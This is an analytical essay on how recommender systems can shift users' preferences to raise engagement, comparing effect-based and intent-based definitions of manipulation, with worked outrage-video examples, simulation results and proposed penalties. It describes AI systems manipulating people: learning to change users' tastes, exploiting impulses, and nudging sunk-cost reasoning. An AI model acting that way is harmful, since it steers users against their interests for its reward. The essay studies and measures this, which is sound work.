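# Defining manipulation of user preferences by recommender systems: by effect or by intent

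## How recommenders learn preferences and can change them

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Netflix, Spotify and Amazon run them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender often works without a query, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. The software therefore largely determines what a person sees next, and what people see can change what they like.

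Suppose that over a year a platform's users come to want different things and use the platform more. One definition of manipulation depends on the effect, which here is that preferences changed and use rose. Another depends on whether anyone, or the system itself, aimed at the change. The two definitions can give different answers for the same user watching the same videos, partly because of how the software works.

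### Prediction, ranking and reward

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the usual design of recommenders from company blogs, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. The system starts from everything it could show, possibly millions of items. Automated moderation removes some, and a first pass that takes little computation cuts the rest to about 500 that the user might care about. A larger model then scores each one. A last step adjusts the order, for instance so that one account doesn't fill the screen.

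The platform's aims enter through the score. Engineers train models on records of past behaviour to predict how likely this user is to like, comment on or share this item, and the system adds the predictions up with weights. The philosopher Étienne Brown reproduces an illustrative formula from Thorburn and colleagues in *Recommended Selves* (2026):

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

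The positive terms represent engagement, meaning recorded behaviour that the platform counts as success, and "optimizing for engagement" refers to these terms. Thorburn and colleagues add that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone, because there are also negative terms. The main feed of X follows the same pattern. In the code behind it, xAI's *X algorithm*, a model based on Grok predicts engagement probabilities for each post, and a weighted combination of them gives the final score.

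Such a formula does not account for whether the user's tastes have changed since last month. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could therefore replace a user's preferences entirely and still score well on standard metrics, as long as the user stayed engaged.

### One step ahead or many

A recommender's policy is the rule by which it turns what it has observed of a user into the next recommendations. A myopic recommender has a policy that optimizes only the response to the next recommendation. A long-horizon recommender maximizes engagement summed over many recommendations, usually through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which software tries actions and shifts its policy toward whatever earned more reward in total. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User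 Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a paper from Pinterest, write the ideal goal as the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here each R is 1 if the user comes back within a set time after that recommendation and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. When γ is near zero, only the first term matters much, and the system is close to myopic.

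Retention is hard to optimize directly because return visits are rare, come late, and are hard to credit to any particular recommendation. Pinterest's engineers therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts return. They estimated that after opening and saving a home-feed item, a user makes 7.8 more feed views before leaving, compared with 4.45 from the home feed in general. The engineers acknowledge that these are correlations. They then trained their ranking models on a discounted sum of the saves, downloads and similar actions that follow a recommendation. Engagement and retention both rose in live experiments, and Pinterest now uses the method on its home feed, search, related items and notifications.

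This blurs the textbook distinction a little, because such a model may still score one item at a time, but its training signal includes what users did afterwards. *RecoMind* (2025) reports significant engagement gains from a more direct approach, using a reinforcement-learning policy on a video streaming platform. The motive for looking further ahead can be benign. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, one original reason was to get away from clickbait, which attracts the next click but does badly after that.

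### Stated, revealed and latent preferences

A preference is what a user likes or would choose. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes two standard ways to learn it. Researchers can ask people, which yields stated preferences, or infer preferences from people's choices, which yields revealed preferences. People misreport their preferences, and the wording of a question sways their answers. Choices are also an imperfect guide, because people are not fully rational and can only pick from what is on offer. Platforms mostly rely on choices. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that the industry has largely dropped systems built on users' ratings because they predict behaviour less well.

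Mathematical models use a third notion, the latent preference, which is a hidden quantity that determines how likely a user is to engage with each kind of item. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u, and each item as another list, x. The item's value to that user is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and an assumed rule turns these values into the probabilities that the user chooses each item. A preference shift is then a change in u over time, whatever its cause. The modeller can estimate u only from what the user picks.

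An example from Brown shows how loosely viewing behavior can be tied to preference. Someone scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds on the next. They may enjoy videos like the second one. Or it may merely have caught their eye, and they may have no preference between the two, wish they had been shown the first kind instead, or think both a waste of time. They may have hated it, or their spouse may have started talking to them. The platform records the same twelve seconds of viewing time in all six cases.

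More behavioural data will not necessarily reveal what people prefer. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rational they are from observed behaviour. For example, someone who watches outrage videos every night may love them or may be bad at stopping. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, conclude that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. A definition of manipulation based on "preference change" therefore has the same problem.

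### Learning a taste or making one

People's behaviour shapes their preferences as well as resulting from them. People tend to like what they have often seen. They also treat their past behaviour as evidence of what they think. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered the answers that participants had just given. The participants often changed their views to match the altered answers.

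A recommender affects what users do, and engineers then retrain it on that behavior. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) examines this feedback problem. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* models a process in which users drift toward the recommended content, the system adapts to their new preferences, and their interests narrow. Engagement can rise during this process.

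A user might click on one in five of the outrage videos they are shown in January and four in five in June. The system may have become better at picking the outrage videos this person always liked, the person's preferences may have changed for outside reasons, such as an election, or the recommendations may have changed them. Ashton and Franklin argue that these explanations become difficult to tell apart when the system keeps learning.

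Another possibility is that the user discovered a taste they already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), an economics paper, models a consumer who is unsure of her preferences and learns from the gap between how much she expected to enjoy something and how much she did. A provider chooses what she gets to try. She learns more about what she likes from varied offerings, because similar ones mostly repeat the same information. Brown describes a real case in which the BBC journalist Ellie House realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Whether House's preferences changed depends on whether "preferences" means what she would enjoy or what she would have chosen beforehand.

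Separating these explanations takes knowledge of what the user would have wanted under different recommendations. Ordinary logs don't contain it.

### The gardening example

In a small numerical example of this mechanism, a user clicks on a gardening video with chance 0.5 and on a political outrage video with chance 0.2. The recommender shows one video per round for ten rounds. Gardening videos do not change these chances. Each outrage video shown raises the chance of a click on the next one by 0.15, up to a maximum of 0.8.

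| Round | Chance of a click on outrage, if shown every round | Expected clicks so far, outrage only | Expected clicks so far, gardening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.70 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 3.30 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 6.50 | 5.0 |

A myopic recommender compares 0.5 expected clicks for gardening with 0.2 for outrage and shows gardening. This leaves the user's preferences unchanged, so it makes the same choice in every round and collects 5.0 expected clicks over ten rounds. Showing outrage in all ten rounds yields 6.5. The two policies tie at five rounds, so only a system with a longer horizon gains by changing the user. Discounting works like a shorter horizon. With γ below about 0.76, gardening has the higher discounted total even over all ten rounds.

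Myopia protects this user less than it seems to, because real recommenders experiment to learn what people like. Three outrage videos shown as trials would raise the chance of a click to 0.65, and a myopic system with up-to-date estimates would then choose outrage even without further trials. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues likewise warn that myopic systems can influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

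The best-known version of this worry is in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell argued that an algorithm built to maximize clicks does best by changing users "so that they become more predictable", rather than by finding what they already like. He claimed that people with more extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm learns to push users toward such views. Predictable users are useful because the algorithm can get more clicks from them. Suppose two people each click on half of all videos, one strictly by topic and the other at random. A recommender that has learned which topics the first person clicks on can get a click from them nearly every time, but from the second person only half the time. A preference can also be profitable for other reasons. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues mention that a platform may have more content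 for some tastes, or that strong tastes may produce more engagement than weak ones.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences but doubts that existing systems did. It argues that changing people is hard, so the gain from it might be too small to detect amid noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes new information from new preferences, since someone who hears of a channel and then watches all of it may want just what they wanted before. This is a fair objection to Russell's claim about current systems, and simulations can't answer it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned a policy that changed simulated users'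 content preferences, but the experimenters had designed those users so that recommendations could change them. The gardening example makes the same assumption with its 0.15.

### Five cases and four features

Five cases are enough to pull the competing definitions apart.

- *Learned shift.* A long-horizon recommender in the gardening example learns to show outrage from the first round, and the user changes as described. Its makers did not foresee this.
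- *Incidental shift.* The user starts with a 0.6 chance of clicking on outrage, so even a myopic recommender would show it in preference to gardening. The chance then rises to 0.8 all the same.
- *Welcome discovery.* A music recommender leads a listener to jazz. The listener is glad of it and listens more than before.
- *Requested change.* A user asks a recommender to bring them to enjoy mathematics. It chooses videos to that end, and they do come to enjoy it.
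- *Failed plan.* Staff at a platform set out to hook users and adjust the recommender accordingly. The users' preferences do not move.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found four features in them: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change something about people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training, though it may never act on that incentive, for lack of data or training. Intent, in their sense, requires that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, a condition meant to exclude accidental influence. They add that this implies nothing about a machine's moral status and excuses no designer. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They assess harm by asking whether the person would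 have been better off, on balance, without the influence. The fourth case comes from their remark about someone asking for help to learn more mathematics.

A consequentialist definition classifies influence as manipulation by its effects, such as a preference shift together with a rise in engagement, regardless of what anyone intended. Using such a definition doesn't require accepting consequentialist ethics. An intent-based definition counts influence as manipulation only if the manipulator intended it. The manipulator may be a company, a member of its staff or, more contentiously, the recommender. Harm fits most easily into consequentialist definitions, and covertness can be part of either kind. Incentive is harder to classify because it is a fact about how engineers trained the system, rather than an effect on the user or an intention.

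## Defining manipulation by its effect on preferences and engagement

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) explicitly defines manipulation by its consequences. Under this definition, a recommender has manipulated a user if the user's preferences change during the interaction and "this change results in an increase in the platform's revenue". Revenue includes clicks as well as purchases. Zhu, Qin and colleagues added the definition when they revised the paper, and the journal version came out in February 2024.

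Read literally, the definition covers any change that happens while someone is using the platform. A user who gets interested in politics because of an election, and then clicks on more political videos, would count as manipulated. This hardly matters in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, where users change in response to the lists they see. For real users, the definition needs a third condition, that the recommender caused the change.

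### The three conditions

Let u₀ be a user's preferences before using the recommender, u₁ their preferences afterwards, and u₁* what their preferences would have been at that later time without the recommender's influence. Let d measure the difference between two sets of preferences, and let δ be the smallest difference that counts. Let E be the engagement the platform collected, and E* the engagement the same recommendations would have collected if they had not shifted the user's preferences.

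- Change: d(u₁, u₀) > δ
- Causation: d(u₁, u₁*) > δ
- Gain: E > E*

In the gardening example, the preference is the chance of clicking on an outrage video. The table shows how the conditions apply to two of the test cases, using a feed of gardening videos as the comparison. Choosing a comparison for a real platform is much harder.

| | Learned shift | Incidental shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click on outrage, before | 0.20 | 0.60 |
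| Chance after ten outrage videos | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance after ten gardening videos instead | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Expected clicks from ten outrage videos | 6.50 | 7.75 |
| Expected clicks from them if the chance had not moved | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Expected clicks from ten gardening videos | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Both cases meet all three conditions as long as δ is below 0.2. If an election would have raised the first user's chance to 0.80 whatever the feed showed, the change condition would still hold, but the causation condition would not.

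The change condition misses cases where a recommender keeps preferences from changing. Suppose a user who clicks on 80% of outrage videos would have tired of them by spring, but the feed keeps the habit going. The user's preferences are the same as before, yet the recommender has made a large difference. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines a similar possibility, that Amazon's book recommender has made it harder over time for customers to change their preferences, and suggests that companies shaping preferences for profit could plausibly count as manipulation. A definition meant to cover entrenched tastes should probably drop the change condition and rely on causation.

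The gain condition also has two readings. Zhu and colleagues' phrase "this change results in" suggests comparing the same videos with and without the shift, as the definition of E* does. A platform would rather compare the policy with another policy. The two comparisons can give different answers. After only four outrage videos, the user in the learned shift has produced 1.70 expected clicks, against 0.80 if their preferences had stayed put, so the shift has raised engagement. But four gardening videos would have produced 2.00, so engagement is still lower than it would have been under a policy of recommending gardening videos.

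### Measuring the effect on simulated users

Zhu and colleagues built a simulation framework, Mirror, to measure manipulation. It first shows each simulated user every item separately and records how likely the user is to click on it, treating these likelihoods as the user's initial preferences. The experimenters then train a recommender on logged data, run it on the same users, and compare their clicks with their initial preferences.

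Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user choosing between forms of transport. When the user sees each option alone, their favourite is a fast, expensive one and their second choice is a slow, cheap one. A third option, the decoy, is slower and more expensive than the cheap one. They calculated that with the favourite at the top of the list, users click on 25.6% of the options shown, and about half of those clicks go to the favourite. With the cheap option and its decoy at the top, the click rate rises to 26.4%, and the favourite's share of clicks falls to 24%.

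Their manipulation score combines the two movements:

ManiScore = exp( max{(F_U − F_D)/(F_U + F_D), 0} + max{(C_D − C_U)/(C_D + C_U), 0} )

C is the click rate and F is the share of clicks that go to initial favourites. D marks the list the user saw and U marks an "unbiased" ranking based on initial preferences. The score runs from 1 to e², or about 7.4. If the favourite-first list is the unbiased ranking, the decoy list scores about 1.44, almost entirely because F falls.

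The formula doesn't quite match the definition. Because it adds the two terms, either one alone can push the score above 1. A ranking that got more clicks and sent a larger share of them to the user's favourites would count as slightly manipulative, which seems undesirable.

A second measure, Preference Shift, is used for changes over many rounds. It compares the user's ranked list of favourites at the start with the list later on, giving most weight to the top. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Because it depends on rank, it can miss changes in the strength of a preference. In the incidental shift, outrage is the user's favourite topic throughout, so the measure stays at 0 while the chance of a click rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

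Zhu and colleagues ran four simulated environments, two with hand-written rules for user behaviour and two with user models learned from data. Algorithms with higher click rates also tended to manipulate more. Algorithms that consider how the items in a list affect one another got more clicks than those that score each item separately, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. Algorithms that use recent history shifted preferences more. These results depend on how the simulated users respond, and in the transport example the experimenters had chosen a model of user choice in which decoys work.

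### Variants of the definition

The broadest variant counts any significant change in preference as manipulation, whether or not the platform gains. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute this view to Zhu and colleagues, which is only partly fair. The view fits the Preference Shift measure, but even the first version of Zhu and colleagues' paper, the version Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite, described manipulation as users clicking on more items while a smaller proportion of those items are favourites.

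Their criticism of the broad variant is right. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note that any recommender policy has some influence on preferences. If the threshold is low enough, every recommender counts as manipulating all of its users, and the word no longer distinguishes manipulation from other influence.

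Stray and colleagues use a narrower variant, which counts a recommender as manipulative if it shifts preferences in a way that raises engagement but harms some other value, even if nobody intended it. By values they mean what a person or group considers important in life, such as well-being, privacy and safety. On this variant, the learned shift is manipulation if, for example, the outrage videos make the user miserable, while the welcome discovery is manipulation only if the extra jazz listening harms something that matters to the listener. The difficulty is that values conflict, as Stray and colleagues themselves stress. Entertaining content may suit a user now while more informative content would serve them better later, so a shift toward either one harms some value, and someone has to decide which harms count.

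A third variant doesn't mention preferences at all. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper by Kenton and colleagues about systems that communicate in language, counts a communication as manipulative if a human registers something from the system and responds in a way that benefits the system, for any of three causes:

- the system has bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
- the human has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion;
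- the human is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost on them for not complying.

"Benefit" here means a better result on the system's own training objective, such as a higher reward. The definition applies fairly easily to recommenders. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a recommender that nudges users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it. This is a well-known reasoning error, the sunk cost fallacy, and it increases the recommender's watch time. The case therefore fits Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether or not the users' preferences have changed.

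Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is too broad in places. It covers graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and perhaps jokes and stories that play on the emotions. They accept this because, from a safety point of view, they would rather know about such influence even when it benefits the person. Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat the three causes as kinds of harm, but the smoking example shows that a person can end up better off.

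### The case for leaving intent out

Zhu and colleagues set intent aside because it is hard to establish and because they think users suffer equally whatever the motive. For example, a user who spends their evenings angry about politics is just as angry whether or not the engineers meant well.

An effect-based definition also avoids attributing intent to software. Kenton and colleagues leave intent out of their related definition of deception partly because they expect intent to be difficult to ascribe to existing systems, and possibly to future ones.

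Effects that no one foresaw also count. This matters because recommenders learn from data that nobody has fully read. Zhu and colleagues found that their list-ranking model had learned to place a similar but worse option next to the one it was promoting. They had put decoys in the training data on purpose, but a real platform's logs could contain similar patterns by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment in which a campaign for social good made a platform more engaging because the recommender learned from how users reacted to it. The increase in engagement outlasted the campaign. The recommender may only have learned what people already liked, so this isn't a clear case of preference shift, but it shows that a measure with a different purpose can cause a lasting rise in engagement.

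Finally, an auditor can in principle check all three conditions by estimating preferences and engagement under different recommendations, without reading the staff's emails or interpreting the model's internals.

Measuring a recommender's effect on preferences is difficult in practice. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that platforms keep their recommenders secret and have little reason to let in researchers who might embarrass them. When Twitter published parts of its algorithm in 2023, it left out the model weights, which an audit of manipulation would need most. Clicks are also hard to interpret as evidence of preferences. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that people adapt what they click on to shape what they will see later, and that small changes of wording, with no change to the algorithm, had significant effects on behaviour. Users may therefore click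 differently under two recommenders even when their preferences are the same.

### Welcome discoveries and failed plans

The jazz listener meets every condition. They like jazz more than before, the recommender caused the change, and they listen more as a result. They are also glad of it, and few people would call it manipulation. The requested change has the same problem if the user who asked for help with mathematics ends up watching more videos.

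A defender of the definition could answer that the listener, perhaps like Ellie House, only discovered a taste they already had, but this doesn't explain the case of the mathematics student, who did change. A defender could also use "manipulation" neutrally, in the spirit of Kenton and colleagues, to identify an influence and leave someone else to judge whether it was bad. This is consistent but abandons the word's ordinary meaning, and a regulator who fined companies for manipulation in this sense would also be fining them for good music recommendations. The more natural repair is to add a condition that excludes welcome change, as Stray and colleagues do by requiring harm to other values.

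The failed plan has the opposite problem. No preferences changed, so the definition finds no manipulation. I think a defender of the definition can reasonably reply that people often distinguish attempts from completed acts. If a con artist's victim walks away, we can condemn and forbid the attempt without calling it a swindle. But the definition can't give early warning. Auditors who look only for changes in preferences will find nothing at this platform until a later version of the plan works.

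### Exploiting impulses without changing preferences

A platform can also profit at a user's expense without changing their preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will take it away.

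In their model the user has two parts. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences are taken to be the person's real ones. System 1 is impulsive. Each item has an average value v to system 2, and viewing it costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Otherwise it is done, and further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, and when it does, the user goes straight on to the next one, done or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The averages for a visit are then:

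items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that system 2 wants, and the second covers the time after that. If the net benefit is negative, the user foresees this and stays away. The results below use v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
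| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Engagement peaks at p = 5/6, where the user views ten items and gets no net benefit from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the net benefit at peak engagement is always zero when the platform varies only moreishness. The platform can't detect this problem from session lengths, because content with no moreishness that held system 2's interest for longer (q = 0.9) would also produce visits of ten items, but with a net benefit of 10.

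The content differs between rows of the table, but the user's preferences are the same in all of them. The change and causation conditions are therefore not met, even though the user loses everything they were getting from the platform. An intent-based definition may also miss this case, because the platform in this model is trying to make its users happy and mistakes long visits for satisfaction.

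Zhu and colleagues can include such cases because they assume that observed behaviour truly reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Under this assumption, someone who keeps scrolling after they meant to stop prefers scrolling for now, so their preferences have changed. The transport example relies on the same assumption, since a decoy alters which option people pick without altering how much they care about speed or price. But if whatever people do is what they prefer, then nearly anything that raises clicks has also changed preferences, and the definition comes close to counting every successful change to a feed as manipulation.

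The defender seems better off conceding the point and calling this exploitation, a separate wrong that needs its own rule. The definition is then about preferences, as claimed, but it does little to help the many users who, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms.

### Does the gain explain the influence?

The gain condition requires the preference shift to raise engagement, but it doesn't require the recommender to have produced the shift because of the extra engagement. The definition therefore treats the learned shift and the incidental shift alike, even though they differ in this respect.

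The learned and incidental shifts differ in whether the recommender would still show outrage videos if they had no effect on the user's preferences. In the learned shift, ten outrage videos would then bring in 2.0 expected clicks against 5.0 for gardening, and a long-horizon recommender would learn to show gardening. It showed outrage because of what outrage did to the user. In the incidental shift, outrage would still bring in more expected clicks, 6.0 against 5.0, so the extra 1.75 clicks that came from the shift don't explain why the recommender showed it.

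The definition from Kenton and colleagues has the same gap. It requires a benefit to the system, to separate manipulation that the training objective rewards from plain error, which can have many causes, including chance. But an error can also happen to benefit the system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that tries actions more or less at random and does something covert and harmful that its objective happens to reward. To them this looks accidental, and a definition that counts it as manipulation seems somewhat too lax.

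A defender of the effect-based definition can leave it unchanged, since it was meant to track effects and the user is equally affected in both cases. Or they can add a clause saying that the gain must explain the influence. This would exclude the incidental shift, but an auditor could no longer apply the definition by looking at users alone. They would need to know how the engineers trained the system and what it would have done under different rewards.

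One case can also turn into the other over time. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that even when a model optimizes only short-term measures, its developers keep retraining and adjusting it, and this outer process may favour whatever raises long-run profits. Suppose a platform tries two versions of a myopic recommender, and one happens to make its users fonder of outrage. After six months, that version has higher engagement, so the platform keeps it. The shift in preferences began as a windfall, but it is now part of why the platform still uses that recommender.

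## Choosing a baseline for measuring preference change

The causation condition compares a user's preferences with u₁*, the preferences they would have had at that time without the recommender's influence. Nobody can observe u₁*, because each user sees only one feed. An auditor has to decide what "without the recommender's influence" means and then estimate u₁*. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a policy of inaction as the baseline for any claim that an AI system has influenced someone. On this definition, a system influences a person if their preferences, beliefs and emotions are likely to develop differently than they would under inaction. An auditor of a recommender still has to define inaction, since an app has to show something when the user opens it.

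### Five possible baselines

The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, u₀. It takes no forecasting, but it counts every later change in preferences as the recommender's effect, including changes caused by other things in the user's life. Goodreads, a site for rating books, introduced its recommender in 2011. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) compares the years before and after, and finds no clear change that could be tied to the launch. The range of genres narrowed gradually after 2012, but the catalogue, the users' histories and the users themselves were changing too.

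Initial preferences may also be bad to preserve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob starts without such beliefs, judging the system by his initial preferences protects him. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves his initial preferences will reinforce those beliefs and draw him back if he drifts away.

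The other candidates all replace the recommender with something else:

- *A random recommender* removes the algorithm's choices but keeps the catalogue. If most of the catalogue is outrage, so is most of the random feed.
- *A chronological feed* shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think it may be the most common choice in research on how algorithms amplify content. But earlier recommendations may have led the user to those accounts.
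- *A rival's recommender* is often the realistic alternative, since someone who leaves one video app will probably open another. If both companies train for engagement, though, both may change the user in the same way, and the comparison will show nothing.
- *No platform at all* is closest to the everyday meaning of "without". It measures the effect of everything on the platform, including friends' messages, and not just the ranking.

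The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much less people would watch on Netflix under other recommenders. The drop was 16% with random recommendations, 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and 4% with matrix factorization, an older way of inferring tastes from viewing patterns. These figures are about engagement, but a measure of preference change depends on the baseline in the same way.

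### Predicting preferences under another policy

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted platforms to estimate preference shifts before deploying a new policy. Their method uses the representation described earlier, in which an item x is worth x·u to a user with preferences u. At each step the recommender shows a slate of items and the user picks one. Nobody specifies in advance how preferences change. A neural network learns this from logs of slates and choices:

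1. The network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. An assumed choice model turns those preferences and the next slate into a probability for each item. In their experiments, the probability of choosing x is proportional to its share of the slate times exp(β x·u), where a larger β means a more consistent user.
3. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices that users actually made.
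4. To test a new policy, the experimenters let it pick a slate, draw a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities, add both to the user's history and repeat. Averaging many such runs gives the forecast.

A forecast from users' preferences today can miss changes the current recommender has already caused. In a second version of the method, one network therefore infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices. Another then estimates u₁* by predicting how the user would have developed from that point under a different policy.

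### Safe shifts and the distance D

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues listed some preference shifts they were fairly willing to trust, which they called "safe shifts", instead of trying to define bad ones. They proposed investigating any policy whose effects differ greatly from the safe shifts.

The first safe shift Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose is no shift, where the user keeps their initial preferences. They call this proposal very crude. The second is the "natural preference shift", which would ideally be how someone's preferences would develop if they had access to all content and could take it all in. Nobody can do this, so the researchers approximate the natural shift with a random recommender.

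They then measure the gap between the preferences that a policy induces and the safe ones:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chose at step t under the policy being tested, uₜ is the user's preferences under that policy, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what those preferences would have been under the baseline. The formula calculates the value of the same items under each set of preferences. The first term is the engagement. With initial preferences as the baseline, D equals E − E* from the gain condition, so it both detects a shift and measures how much the platform gained from it.

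D can also serve as a penalty in training. Let V₀ be the total value of the chosen items under the initial preferences, and Vᵣ their value under the preferences that a random recommender would have produced. Subtracting both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives

E − ν₁(E − V₀) − ν₂(E − Vᵣ) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁V₀ + ν₂Vᵣ

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues gave E, V₀ and Vᵣ equal weight, which amounts to setting each ν to one third. The recommender then does best by choosing items that suit the user as they are now, as they were originally and as they would have become with a random feed.

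### Results on simulated users

The experimenters tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. Preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, which is 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite. Users' preferences start near 130°. Users choose most consistently when their preferences are near 270°, with a smaller peak in consistency at 80°, and more consistent users generate more engagement. Users drift toward preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the present one.

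Under a random feed, users stayed fairly spread out and drifted toward the 80° peak. A long-horizon recommender instead concentrated them in one region on the other side. A myopic recommender did the same, but less strongly. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated histories. The rows for D follow from the others.

| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
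| Engagement, E | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences, V₀ | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by random-feed preferences, Vᵣ | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Summed score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| D against initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
| D against a random feed | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

The recommender trained over a long horizon got more engagement than the myopic one (7.49 versus 5.71), but its items had slightly negative value under the users' initial preferences. Values can be negative because an item at 270°, for example, is worth −0.77 to a user whose preferences are at 130°. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30% and raised its summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. The score rose partly because the penalized system was trained on it. Better evidence of the penalty's effect is that users' preferences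 visibly stayed closer to both baselines under the penalized system.

D was −0.93 here, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since distances can't be negative. The penalized recommender's items suited the users' original preferences better than their current ones. The users' preferences had still changed, and the recommender was partly serving the old ones.

These figures use the simulated users' true dynamics, information no platform has. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the learned model, using 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of them for training. They trained both recommenders entirely on the model's simulated users. Measured by the true preferences, the penalized version scored 15.52 and the unpenalized version 3.36. The model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalized recommender's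 score at more than twice its true value.

The model's estimates of D could be further off. For the long-horizon recommender in the table, the estimated D against initial preferences was 4.30, but the true value was 7.57. A regulator who set a fixed limit on D might approve a system that exceeded it.

### The baseline can contain the change

In the gardening example, the value of a video is the chance that the user clicks on it. Suppose the recommender shows an outrage video in all ten rounds and gets 6.5 expected clicks. Each video is worth 0.2 under the user's initial preferences, so all ten are worth 2.0 and D is 6.5 − 2.0 = 4.5.

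If the baseline is instead a feed that alternates gardening and outrage, starting with gardening, the user's chance of clicking on outrage over the ten rounds would be 0.20, 0.20, 0.35, 0.35, 0.50, 0.50, 0.65, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.80. The ten outrage videos are worth 5.0 by these preferences, and D is only 1.5.

| Baseline | Value of the ten outrage videos | D | Chance of a click on outrage after the baseline feed |
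|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Gardening every round | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Alternating, gardening first | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Alternating, outrage first | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Random choice each round | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.76 on average |
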